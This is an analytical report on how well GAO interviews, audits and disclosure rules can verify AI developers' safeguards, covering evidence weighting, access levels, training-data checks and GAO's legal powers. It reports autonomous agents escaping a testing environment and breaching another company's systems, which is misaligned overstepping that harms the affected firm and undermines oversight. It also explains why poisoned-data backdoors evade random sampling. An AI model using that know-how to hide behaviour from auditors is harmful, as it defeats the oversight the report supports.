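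The gap is widest for data and performance. Participants in GAO's expert forum for the framework said that organizations should give outside assessors their test results, change logs and a copy of the model or its code. GAO also wrote that organizations buying AI should use the contract to secure access to data, models and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A buyer can insist on this before paying, but GAO was only interviewing the eight developers.

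Interviews also have a smaller role in the framework than they had in 2024. For the governance practices, GAO tells auditors to collect and review documents and interview the people involved, so they can check each interview against a plan or an organizational chart. In 2024, GAO often had to use interviews in place of records, as it did for the multi-disciplinary teams.

Meeting the framework would not prove that a safeguard works either. A developer could have clear goals, a detailed risk plan and well-defined roles, and still sell a model that any patient user can jailbreak. The performance practices come closest to showing whether a safeguard works, because they call for precise, reproducible measures and a check against them. But the framework leaves the organization to define those measures, so a developer could choose ones that are easy to meet.

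### How far a statement should change a reader's mind

The difference between a statement and a test can be put into numbers. A developer's statement supports the claim that its safeguard works only if developers with failing safeguards are less likely to make it. Bayes' rule expresses this with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the safeguard works ÷ chance of the evidence if it does not)

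The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the evidence changes very little.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for real companies. In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, half have a working safeguard, meaning that their red teaming finds serious flaws and leads to repairs. With no other information, the chance that a particular developer in the group has a working safeguard is 50%.

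Suppose GAO interviews 100 developers with a working safeguard and 100 without one, and 95 of the first group and 90 of the second say they red team. Of the 185 developers who say this, 95 have a working safeguard. The statement therefore raises the reader's confidence that a developer has a working safeguard from 50% to about 51%.

Suppose instead that an outside tester attacks each developer's model, and that 90% of working safeguards and 20% of defective ones pass. Then 110 developers pass, 90 of them with a working safeguard, so a pass raises the chance that a safeguard works to about 82%. A failure is even more informative, because only 10 of the 90 developers that fail have a working safeguard, which lowers the chance to about 11%.

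Every developer in this example could be honest, because a developer can spend weeks on red teaming, believe the results and still miss the flaw that matters. The statement is weak evidence because almost every developer would make it. GAO would learn more when a developer does not say it red teams, since only five of those 15 developers (33%) have a working safeguard.

GAO could learn more from an interview by asking for something that is hard to supply without a working safeguard, such as dated records of three flaws that the red team found and their repairs. Suppose half of developers have a working safeguard, and 80% of those could produce the records, compared with only 30% of the others. A developer that produced them would then have about a 73% chance of having a working safeguard. That is much closer to the value of the test, and GAO would need only the developer's cooperation.

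### Why eight interviews are not eight times as good

Each of the eight companies was describing its own safeguards, so the fact that they gave the same answer adds little support to any one company's claim. A reader can learn very little about whether Meta's red team is any good from what Amazon says about its own. In the example, GAO would end up with eight separate beliefs, each held with about 51% confidence.

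The companies' answers could provide stronger evidence together if they all addressed the same question, such as whether a red-teaming method that all eight use works. If the answers were independent, the likelihood ratio of 1.06 would apply eight times, raising confidence from 50% to about 61%. It would take 28 such answers to provide as much evidence as one passed test.

The eight answers were probably not independent, though. GAO chose the companies from those that had made commitments to the White House in 2023, and several developers said they test in the same risk areas that year's executive order had named. Each company had good reason to give the approved answer whatever its red team found. If this fully explains all eight answers, the last seven add almost no evidence, and confidence stays near 51%.

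But if GAO wants to know only whether leading developers say they red team, eight interviews are plainly better than one.

### What interviews and documents can establish

A public statement gives later investigators something to check. If a company writes that it will test every new model for a certain danger, anyone can later ask to see the test results, and the company can't easily deny having made the promise. Vague promises are much less useful. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI, but neither has defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Without those terms, nobody could show that a company had broken its word.

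Interviews and documents can also show what is normal in an industry. A legislator can learn from GAO's list of common practices that large developers already accept that they should do red teaming and monitoring. A law that only required developers to "conduct red teaming" would therefore change little at these companies. A requirement to report what the testers found, and what happened next, would be much more demanding.

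The developers' admissions that their models can fail are credible, because they run against the companies' own interests, but they are very general. A developer with an excellent model would print the same warning as one with a poor model, partly because the warning places some of the responsibility on the user. The likelihood ratio, as used in the worked example, is again close to 1, so the warnings don't help a reader tell a good safeguard from a bad one. They show only that no developer claims a perfect safeguard. A specific admission, such as the developer's paper about a prompt injection that had worked on an earlier model, is more useful.

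GAO's best evidence concerns what the companies did not disclose. GAO's staff could establish that a model card gives no detailed account of the training data just by reading the card, and anyone can check this in the same document. Without that account, outsiders cannot tell whether the undisclosed data is bad.

### How well companies' claims matched their conduct by 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has compared what AI companies say with what they do. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

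Four of the nine companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. Some said that whether they paused would now depend on what competitors did. These four make up half of the companies GAO interviewed, if Google DeepMind is counted as part of Google. The Future of Life Institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differed from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

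The index also gives examples of safeguards that are weaker in practice than on paper. The reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can override it. An auditor who read only Meta's policy and OpenAI's organizational chart would miss both problems.

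The grades for risk assessment are the most relevant to GAO's interviews, because the institute based them on tests that companies had run, not on their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and Meta received a D+. GAO's readers learn that developers evaluate their models before release, but they can't see such differences between companies.

These findings are limited because the institute has a strong position on AI risk, the experts chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential. The experts also relied on public material and companies' survey answers, so they were mostly comparing one set of documents with another. And a company that publicly withdraws a pledge has not necessarily lied about it. The index shows that commitments can change within two or three years, but not how often companies falsely tell interviewers that they test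 their models.

The Future of Life Institute reports that the same four companies once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. A policy that a developer accurately described to GAO for its 2024 assessment may therefore no longer exist.

### Is it still worth asking?

Interviews can cover many subjects quickly. In about four months, drawing on some earlier work, GAO covered eight companies and everything from data collection to monitoring. A tester who spent those months on one kind of misuse would know much more about that misuse but nothing about where the training data came from. According to the handbook, GAO finds interviews good for answering "how" and "why" questions, following up on unexpected answers and planning later work such as surveys. An outsider testing a chatbot can see that it refuses a request, but may need an engineer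 to explain which of several safeguards caused the refusal.

GAO could cover so much so quickly because it accepted short answers, and it could rely on the companies to cooperate because they decided what to share. Both conditions limit what the evidence can prove. GAO warns its own staff that they may be tempted to generalize from interviews beyond the cases they selected, and that a few extreme answers can distort the results when the number of cases is small.

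Critics can also object that GAO selected the developers most likely to look good, but GAO did not present these leading companies as typical. The selection strengthens some of its findings. If companies that had promised the White House to manage AI risks would not describe their training data in detail, there is little reason to expect more from companies that had promised nothing. Favorable findings can't be extended to other companies in this way, so red teaming at Microsoft is no evidence that a small start-up does it too.

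Companies that are willing to answer questions may have better practices than those that aren't. Five of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index answered its survey, and those five had the highest overall scores. The method partly explains this, because the institute gives credit for taking part and the answers can fill gaps in the public record. Still, an investigator who hears only from companies that volunteer should expect to hear about better-than-average practices.

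The companies' incentive to present themselves well is a harder problem. A company has something to lose if it is caught misleading Congress's investigators, which should discourage false statements about facts that a former employee or a rival could expose, such as whether the company has a red team. That risk does little to discourage a phrase like "advanced security measures", which is almost impossible to prove false. GAO's auditors would therefore do well to give more weight to the details a developer volunteers than to its general assurances.

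The most serious objection is that GAO did not test any of the practices. GAO can fairly reply that its task was to describe them and that it openly said it had not evaluated their effectiveness, but its assessment still does not show Congress whether the safeguards work. Even without running its own tests, GAO could have asked each developer for the full results of tests the developer had already run, including the failures. GAO does not say in the assessment whether it did.

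## What stays hidden without access to training data?

GAO wrote in 2024 that it could not evaluate how AI developers curated their training data because the developers had not shared the details. Many questions about safeguards depend on that data, such as whether the developer removed personal information, used copyrighted work, filtered out dangerous material, or missed signs of tampering, and whether the data included questions used to test the model. Testers can answer parts of these questions by using the finished model, but the rest require the data itself or records of how the developer chose and cleaned it.

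### What an examiner can see

The usual vocabulary for access comes from software testing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, used it to describe four main kinds:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends prompts to the model and sees only its outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities from which it picks its next word.
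- **White-box:** the auditor can examine the whole model, including its parameters (also called weights), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees how the developer built and uses the model, through material such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three. For example, anyone can download the weights of some models without seeing any of their training data. In 2024, GAO had a limited form of outside-the-box access through interviews and model cards. Casper and colleagues note that a model card is much less informative than full records of training and testing.

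Other researchers define access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data as part of white-box access, so readers of a "white-box" audit still have to check whether the auditor saw the data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) avoids this problem by defining levels that cover both model access and information. The lowest level combines black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

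Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access. Testers who see only outputs can find failures, but they can't prove there are none, because they can't try every possible prompt. They also can't distinguish the model's own behavior from the effects of the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

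The argument for black-box testing is that it examines what the public gets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the outputs show how the system would behave in practice and partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Since a minimum leaves room for more, this position conflicts less with calls for deeper access than it may appear to, but it is harder to decide which questions require that access.

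Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied that problem by experiment. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far each could see into a model, how many of the model's responses it could use, and how large the auditing network was. The answer depended on the task:

- To estimate whether a model treated two groups of people differently, the auditor mainly needed more responses. Seeing inside the model helped very little.
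- To catch a developer who secretly substituted the model's response to a different input, the auditor had to see more than the final prediction. With predictions alone it did no better than guessing, however many it had.
- To detect lies by a language model, an auditor with 100 transcripts and one internal layer of the model scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers scored 0.90.

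More access did not always produce a better audit. Lie detectors with full access and the most transcripts averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but 0.67 on other kinds.

None of these experiments tested access to training data. Goyal and colleagues do cite an earlier contest in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query the model. The first team uncovered an objective hidden in the model and the second did not. Since the first team had both the weights and the data, the contest does not show how much the data alone helped.

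### Personal data

Tests run without access to the training data can show that a filter missed a record containing personal data, but not that it caught them all. An examiner with the training text can search it for a particular person or estimate how much personal data remains after filtering.

The finished training data contains only the text that the filter let through. To calculate what share of the targeted text the filter removed, the examiner also needs the text as it was before filtering, which the developer may not have kept.

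The examiner also needs the developer's written rules, because some personal information may be in the training data on purpose. GAO reported that models may use personal information to learn how names and addresses fit into sentences, and to learn about public figures so that they can answer questions about them. Without the rules, an examiner who finds a name and address in the data can't tell whether the filter failed or worked as intended.

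### Leaked test questions

Outsiders can look for signs that a model has memorized a test by writing new questions of similar difficulty. If the model answers 95% of the published questions correctly but 70% of the new ones, a likely explanation is that the published questions leaked into its training data, although the new questions may be harder than intended. Testers can also give the model the first half of a published question and see whether it supplies the second half word for word.

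An examiner who has the training data can search it for test questions. This works well for exact copies and less well for translations or paraphrases. Curation records would show whether and when the developer removed known test questions, and whether staff later added practice material modeled on the test.

Leakage can distort safety tests too. If a test consists of 500 harmful requests, and the training data includes each of them followed by a refusal, the model may refuse all 500 and still comply with harmful requests it wasn't trained on. Developers rarely give outsiders the means to rule this out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

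### Copyrighted work

When a model reproduces several pages of a novel word for word, the text was almost certainly in its training data. It may have come from a copy of the book or from long quotations on websites. Failure to reproduce the novel is only weak evidence that the book was absent, because models memorize only some of their training data.

A search of the data would usually show whether the book was there, but not how the developer got it. A developer might have bought a copy, licensed the text, scraped it from a website or downloaded a pirated file, and the difference can be expensive. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion, a case that Wan and colleagues mention. An examiner needs purchase records, licenses or download logs to establish how the developer got the book.

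A company's own list of its training data is a poor substitute for the data itself. In a copyright case against Meta, the plaintiffs pointed out that the company had identified only nine magazine issues, over 17 years, as training material for its AI tool. The judge said the likelihood that Meta had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. The plaintiffs could ask the court to press Meta for a fuller answer, whereas GAO's interviewers in 2024 relied on the companies' cooperation.

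### Dangerous material

A chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may never have learned how, or it may have learned and then been trained to refuse. These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, but they differ in how easily someone can undo the protection. Casper and colleagues cite research in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. An auditor with white-box access can use the same technique to find out whether a model that refuses has dangerous knowledge.

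If the model has the knowledge, the auditor still doesn't know why. The filter may have missed a manual, or the model may have pieced the answer together from ordinary textbooks that no sensible filter would remove. Someone would have to search the training data to find out. Such searches can uncover material that developers overlooked. Casper and colleagues describe two searches that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content in widely used training datasets. Outsiders can't run a similar search on a dataset that a company keeps private.

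Filters can discard harmless pages and miss dangerous ones. A crude filter that discards every page containing the word "virus" would remove some dangerous biology along with most advice about flu. The finished collection doesn't show what was discarded, so an examiner would need curation records that include the filter's rules and a sample of the pages it removed.

### Tampering

Data poisoning is the hardest of these problems to detect from outputs, because a tester who doesn't know the pattern that triggers a backdoor will see the model behave normally. Having the weights helps, but Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *ToxScreen* that no method they tried reliably exposed every hidden behavior without the training data.

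According to *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), methods that pick out suspicious training examples assume access to the data, while other methods examine the released model or monitor its inputs and outputs in use. Checking the training data can lead an examiner to the source of the problem, so the developer can remove it before training the next model.

Records of where each document came from, when the developer downloaded it and who could change it afterwards would narrow the search. They would also help an examiner confirm that the data provided is the data the model was trained on, because someone who tampered with the data, or a company embarrassed by it, might have since deleted the evidence.

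### How much a sample of the data can show

Suppose a developer gives an auditor access to all its training documents, and she checks 3,000 at random and finds none with a particular problem. By the 3/*n* rule for random samples, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the documents have the problem. In a collection of one billion documents, almost one million could still have it.

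This method works well for common problems. If 1% of the documents contained a home address, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, and the chance of finding none would be negligible. The auditor could also report with some confidence that a filter had left very little behind.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning training data with about 250 malicious documents could implant a hidden behavior in a language model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, their paper (Souly, Rando and colleagues), found that this number stayed roughly the same for every model tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

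If 250 such documents are scattered through a billion, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes at least one is:

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.00075, or about 0.075%

The auditor would miss all of them more than 99.9% of the time. She would need to sample about 2.8 million documents for an even chance of drawing one, and about 12 million for a 95% chance. Reading 12 million documents at one minute each would take her about 100 years of full-time work, and she would also have to recognize the document when she saw it.

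The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviors or larger models. Anthropic describes the implanted behaviors as simple and low-stakes, and more complex ones might need more documents. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. But even if the number of documents were 100 times higher, the sample of 3,000 would have only about a 7% chance of including one.

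Software can scan every document, but only for what a person has described. It can quickly find a known test question or a list of identification numbers, but it is much less useful against a new kind of tampering, which nobody has described yet.

Curation records can make a random sample of the same size far more likely to include a malicious document. Suppose the records show that one million of the documents came from websites that had recently changed hands, and suppose all 250 malicious documents are among them. A random sample of 3,000 from that million would have about a 53% chance of including at least one, up from 0.075% when sampling from the full dataset. An auditor who can choose between the raw data alone and the data with good records should therefore insist on the records.

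### Why developers refuse

Developers' most common argument against disclosure is that training data is a trade secret. A model's advantage may come partly from how its developer selects and mixes sources, which a competitor could copy. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI has argued in court that competitors could use an incomplete list of its sources to decide what to gather for their own models. California replied that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

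Litigation gives developers another reason to disclose little. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, writes that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be opaque about what their datasets contain and how they made them. A company that publishes a list of the books in its dataset may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs. Secrecy is rational for the company, but the incentive is strongest for the data that outsiders have most reason to see.

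Privacy is a serious reason to limit auditors' access to training data. Data that contains medical details or private conversations exposes people again each time someone new reads it, so even an audit meant to protect privacy could invade it. Goyal and colleagues list personal and sensitive information among the things that deeper access puts at risk. Developers also worry about security, because competitors or criminals could use an auditor's copy of a model if it leaked.

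Trade secrets, privacy and security are good reasons not to publish training data, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a few examiners who work under strict rules. A company worried about litigation may still fear that an examiner's notes will later reach a court, however secure the room where she wrote them.

### Inspection without a copy

Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors examine the data in secure research environments at the developer's own offices, where they can work freely but can't take the model or data away. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors already sign nondisclosure agreements, take confidentiality training and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be more likely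 than auditors to pass knowledge to competitors, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

Auditors could also write the searches and let the developer run them. The developer would first give them a mock version of the model and data, which they would use to write and debug their tests. They would then submit the tests to run on the real model and data. The auditors might learn how many documents contain a valid identification number without seeing any of the numbers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest two further options: showing some material to only part of the audit team, on site, and using AI to summarize or analyze information that is too sensitive to share.

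When the developer runs the search, the auditors have to trust that it used the right data and reported the true result. They could supervise the search or compare its result with the model's output. For example, if the model reproduces a long passage from an obscure website but the search doesn't find it, either the developer searched the wrong collection or the passage entered training by another route. The auditors can then ask the developer which happened.

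Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest. They write that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

Access to a company's offices also does not guarantee a thorough inspection. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

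### What disclosure rules yield

California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information about their training data. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires a "high-level summary" that covers 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. It applies to generative AI systems released to the public since January 2022, except for some security, aviation and defense systems.

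The law gives developers a lot of discretion. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) says the law does not define "high-level", has no compliance mechanism of its own and does not address trade secrets. According to Popular AI, the state may be able to enforce it through its general unfair competition law. xAI is trying to block enforcement, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, so the disclosure duty remains in force.

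OpenAI's summary shows how little a developer may choose to disclose. It lists broad groups of sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (AI-generated) data, and gives a start date for collection of around 2018. Orr notes that it does not explicitly tell copyright holders whether their work is included, or say whether the data contains private information. The summary gives readers about as much information as the eight developers gave GAO in 2024.

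The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content, and regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes the summary as covering the types of data and whether any of the data is copyrighted. This could help a publisher decide whether to investigate further, but it would not let anyone calculate how much personal data a filter missed or check for tampering.

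Orr doubts that more detailed lists would solve the problem, because knowing what a dataset contains does not explain why the developer included it. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, but outsiders don't know how those crawlers select pages. Orr also warns that dataset documentation written afterwards tends to make a messy process look tidier than it was, which is a good reason to ask for records that engineers made at the time. But Orr's argument undersells lists for at least one purpose, because an author who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a searchable list more than an explanation.

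The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose voluntarily or under such rules. Wan and colleagues score each company on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern how it acquires and processes data and what the data contains. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each and shared no information about the data behind their models, according to a summary of the index by Stanford HAI, a university institute.

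Five of the eight companies that GAO interviewed appear in the index. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in a middle group of seven that averaged 36. Meta's score fell by 29 points from the year before, OpenAI's by 14, and the other three companies' scores by between two and six.

Part of the decline comes from the method, since Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. They also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it once published. IBM's score suggests that a developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although a company not competing to build the most capable model may risk less by doing so. Wan and colleagues published their scores just before AB 2013 took effect, so the index does not yet show whether the law has made developers more open.

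## Can GAO make a private AI company open its records?

GAO can usually get the records behind a developer's public summaries only if the developer agrees to share them. It has a broad right to federal agencies' records, but it can compel a private company to produce a record only if a law, a contract or the company's own agreement already gives GAO access to it. Such access rarely covers the records that would show whether a safeguard works, such as filtering logs and full red-teaming results.

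### What the statutes allow

Sections 712 and 717 of title 31 of the U.S. Code require GAO to investigate the use of public money and to evaluate government programs. Neither section requires a private company to answer GAO's questions. If the full Senate ordered GAO to investigate AI developers, GAO would have to do the work, but the developers could still decline to help.

GAO's access rights come from a section of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records* (section 716). It requires federal agencies to give GAO information and lets GAO inspect their records. If an agency delays, GAO can send its head a written request, and the head has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report the refusal to the President, Congress and others, and 20 days later it can sue. If the court orders the agency to comply, a judge can punish an official who disobeys.

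GAO can't sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence, or for records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO. The President or the head of OMB can also block a suit by certifying that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations, but only if the record falls under certain exemptions in public records law.

GAO may issue a private party a subpoena, a legal order to produce records, but only for records "to which the Comptroller General has access by law or by agreement". The subpoena therefore enforces a right of access that GAO already has. The original wording, in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-226* (1980), referred to "contractors, subcontractors, or other non-Federal persons" and had the same limit.

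If a developer built its model with private money and has no federal contract, normally no law or agreement gives GAO access to its records. The developer could refuse to hand over the logs of its personal data filter, for example, and a judge would have no basis for enforcing a GAO subpoena for them.

If a developer promised in writing to provide its red-teaming reports and then changed its mind, GAO could still argue that the promise gave it access "by agreement" and so allowed a subpoena. GAO should ask for such promises before it starts interviewing, although a careful company lawyer would have reason to avoid making them, since they could expose the company to a subpoena.

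Congress has sometimes given GAO direct access to private companies' records:

- **Energy:** Under the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General*, part of a 1970s energy law, GAO can subpoena witnesses as well as documents and require any person to answer written questions, under oath if necessary.
- **Social Security Act programs:** These include Medicare. The Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpenas by Comptroller General* gives the text of a law that lets GAO subpoena any person for records relevant to its reviews of the programs.
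- **Pandemic aid:** In 2020 Congress gave GAO access to records about federal pandemic assistance, including those of private companies that received it. Notes to section 712 in the U.S. Code show that GAO could also interview recipients' staff and inspect their facilities.

These laws show that Congress can give GAO access to private records. The Medicare and pandemic powers are tied to federal programs or money, but the energy law is a closer model for AI because it applies even to companies that have received no federal funds.

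### The test of enforcement

A right to records is less useful if GAO can't enforce it. In 2001, after a request from two senior House Democrats, GAO asked Vice President Dick Cheney for records of an energy policy task force, including records of whom its members had met. Cheney refused. In February 2002 Comptroller General David Walker sued him, the first time GAO had gone to court to get records from the executive branch.

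Judge John Bates dismissed the case, *Walker v. Cheney*, that December. He ruled that Walker lacked standing, which requires a sufficient personal or institutional injury. Neither chamber of Congress had authorized the suit, and no committee had subpoenaed the records. Bates did not decide whether GAO was entitled to the records, and GAO did not appeal.

Congress responded with the GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017, which added a paragraph to section 716. The paragraph authorizes GAO to obtain agency records "including through the bringing of civil actions" and requires courts to recognize this authorization until Congress repeals it. This removes the objection that Congress had not authorized GAO to sue. But standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress can't simply waive, so an agency could still challenge a suit for lack of standing.

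The new authorization mentions only agency records, so it gives GAO no new right to a developer's files. It could help GAO indirectly if a federal agency already holds a developer's documents and refuses to hand them over.

### What a federal contract opens

Many AI developers sell to the government, and those contracts are the most likely way for GAO to gain a right to their records. By law, most negotiated contracts above a set value ($350,000 since October 2025) must let GAO examine the contractor's records that directly pertain to the contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, has long applied this requirement to commercial products too. Under its standard commercial clause, GAO can examine these records until three years after final payment, but the company does not have to create records it would not otherwise keep.

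The government is now rewriting the rulebook. GAO noted in its April 2026 review of AI purchases that most agencies had stopped following the old text while formal rulemaking continued. The rewrite is supposed to keep provisions that statutes require, so GAO should keep its access even if the clause moves or its wording changes.

*Bowsher v. Merck* (1983) is the clearest illustration of the limits of "directly pertain". GAO wanted to see the cost records of Merck, a drug company that had sold standard commercial products to the government at fixed prices. The Supreme Court let GAO examine direct costs, such as manufacturing, but not research and development, marketing or administrative costs that Merck had not assigned to the contracts. The ruling came about ten years after the contracts, by which time a commercial AI model might have had several successors.

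For this purpose, a general AI model resembles Merck's medicines. Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs pays $2 million for staff access to a chatbot that the developer also sells to the public. GAO could probably see the invoices, the usage records that support them and the results of any tests the contract required. The developer would have a strong argument that its training data and general red-teaming results are research records with no direct connection to the sale. If the department had paid for a customized version, GAO would have a much better claim to records of the customization.

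How an agency buys the model, and at what price, can further narrow GAO's access. If the agency buys through a reseller or cloud company, the standard commercial clause covers only that company, not the model's developer. In August 2025, OpenAI offered its chatbot to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. An order of that size is far below the clause's threshold, although a larger contract behind it might include the clause.

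A contract can also require the developer to give its test results to the agency. GAO could then request the results from the agency under section 716, without having to show that they directly pertain to the contract. This works only if the agency includes that requirement in the contract.

### What agencies obtain from vendors

For its April 2026 review, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at four departments and agencies, including 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Most were for services, and most of the licenses were for software that the vendor runs and the agency uses remotely. An agency that buys a model this way gets the model's outputs, but the vendor normally keeps the model and its records.

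Several agencies had not secured even the rights they needed for their own work. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could not share a damage assessment model's outputs with other federal and state bodies, because they had not obtained the necessary data rights. For another FEMA project, which used generative AI to help communities plan for disasters, officials relied on an existing contract to save time. This choice limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to run tests after the award.

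Officials in charge of Maven, a military program that uses AI to identify potential targets in images, said their early contracts lacked the requirements they needed to hold vendors accountable. They later added more specific terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, got an unrequested chatbot as an extra feature of maintenance software. GSA would have found it hard to negotiate for safety records on a product it had not planned to buy.

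None of the review's examples involves an agency obtaining a general model's training data or a developer's internal safety tests. GAO was not looking for such records, and it cautions that its 13 cases do not represent all federal AI purchases. But an agency that can't require a vendor to test its product after the sale is unlikely to have detailed records of how the vendor filtered its training data.

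Some agencies do their own testing instead. GSA repeatedly runs a set of performance tests on leading models for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal employees. GAO can ask GSA for the results, which would be independent evidence of how the models perform, but not of how the developers built them.

The most advanced military work may use a different kind of contract. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from the normal purchasing rules, with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. GAO warns that such agreements can reduce accountability and transparency, and that officials have to decide which protections to include. A separate statute requires military prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to include a clause giving GAO access to records, with exceptions that include some companies new to government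 audits. Even if all four agreements contain the clause, GAO would have to show that the clause covers the records it wants.

### What Congress can demand

Congressional committees can investigate any subject on which Congress could legislate, and they can subpoena documents and testimony from private companies, including those without government contracts. They usually start with a written request, which a company can ignore without penalty.

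On December 11, 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to seven AI companies about scams. MLex's *US Sens. Hawley, Hassan urge AI companies to detail scam-prevention efforts* (2025) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Perplexity. The letter to Anthropic, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2025), contains 16 requests and a deadline of January 14, 2026.

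The senators asked for much of what GAO's 2024 assessment lacks. They wanted the annual number of violations Anthropic had detected and accounts it had suspended for each model. They also asked how many outputs had broken the company's own rules on fraud, whether concerns about personal data had ever delayed a product, and whether Anthropic regularly audited its training data for personal information from hacks and leaks.

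Neither the senators nor the companies appear to have published any answers. In April 2026, Hassan sent similar requests to four voice-cloning companies, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). The committee's Democrats published a report on scams in October. ABC News' *Cyberscams bilk Americans out of billions and few get money back* (2026) includes figures that several federal agencies gave the committee, such as the $336 million that the FBI returned to victims in 2025, but none from AI companies. The report was mainly about federal agencies, so the lack of company figures doesn't prove that the companies refused to answer.

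Letters can change what companies do even if they produce little public evidence. In another inquiry, the Joint Economic Committee announced that registered data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, had improved their privacy options after pressure from Senator Hassan. This is the senator's own account of her success, but outsiders can check whether a website has made opting out easier, which they can't do with an AI company's private count of banned scammers.

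Hawley opened a separate inquiry in September 2026 into the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due on October 1 (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the inquiry by pointing to the report the company had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

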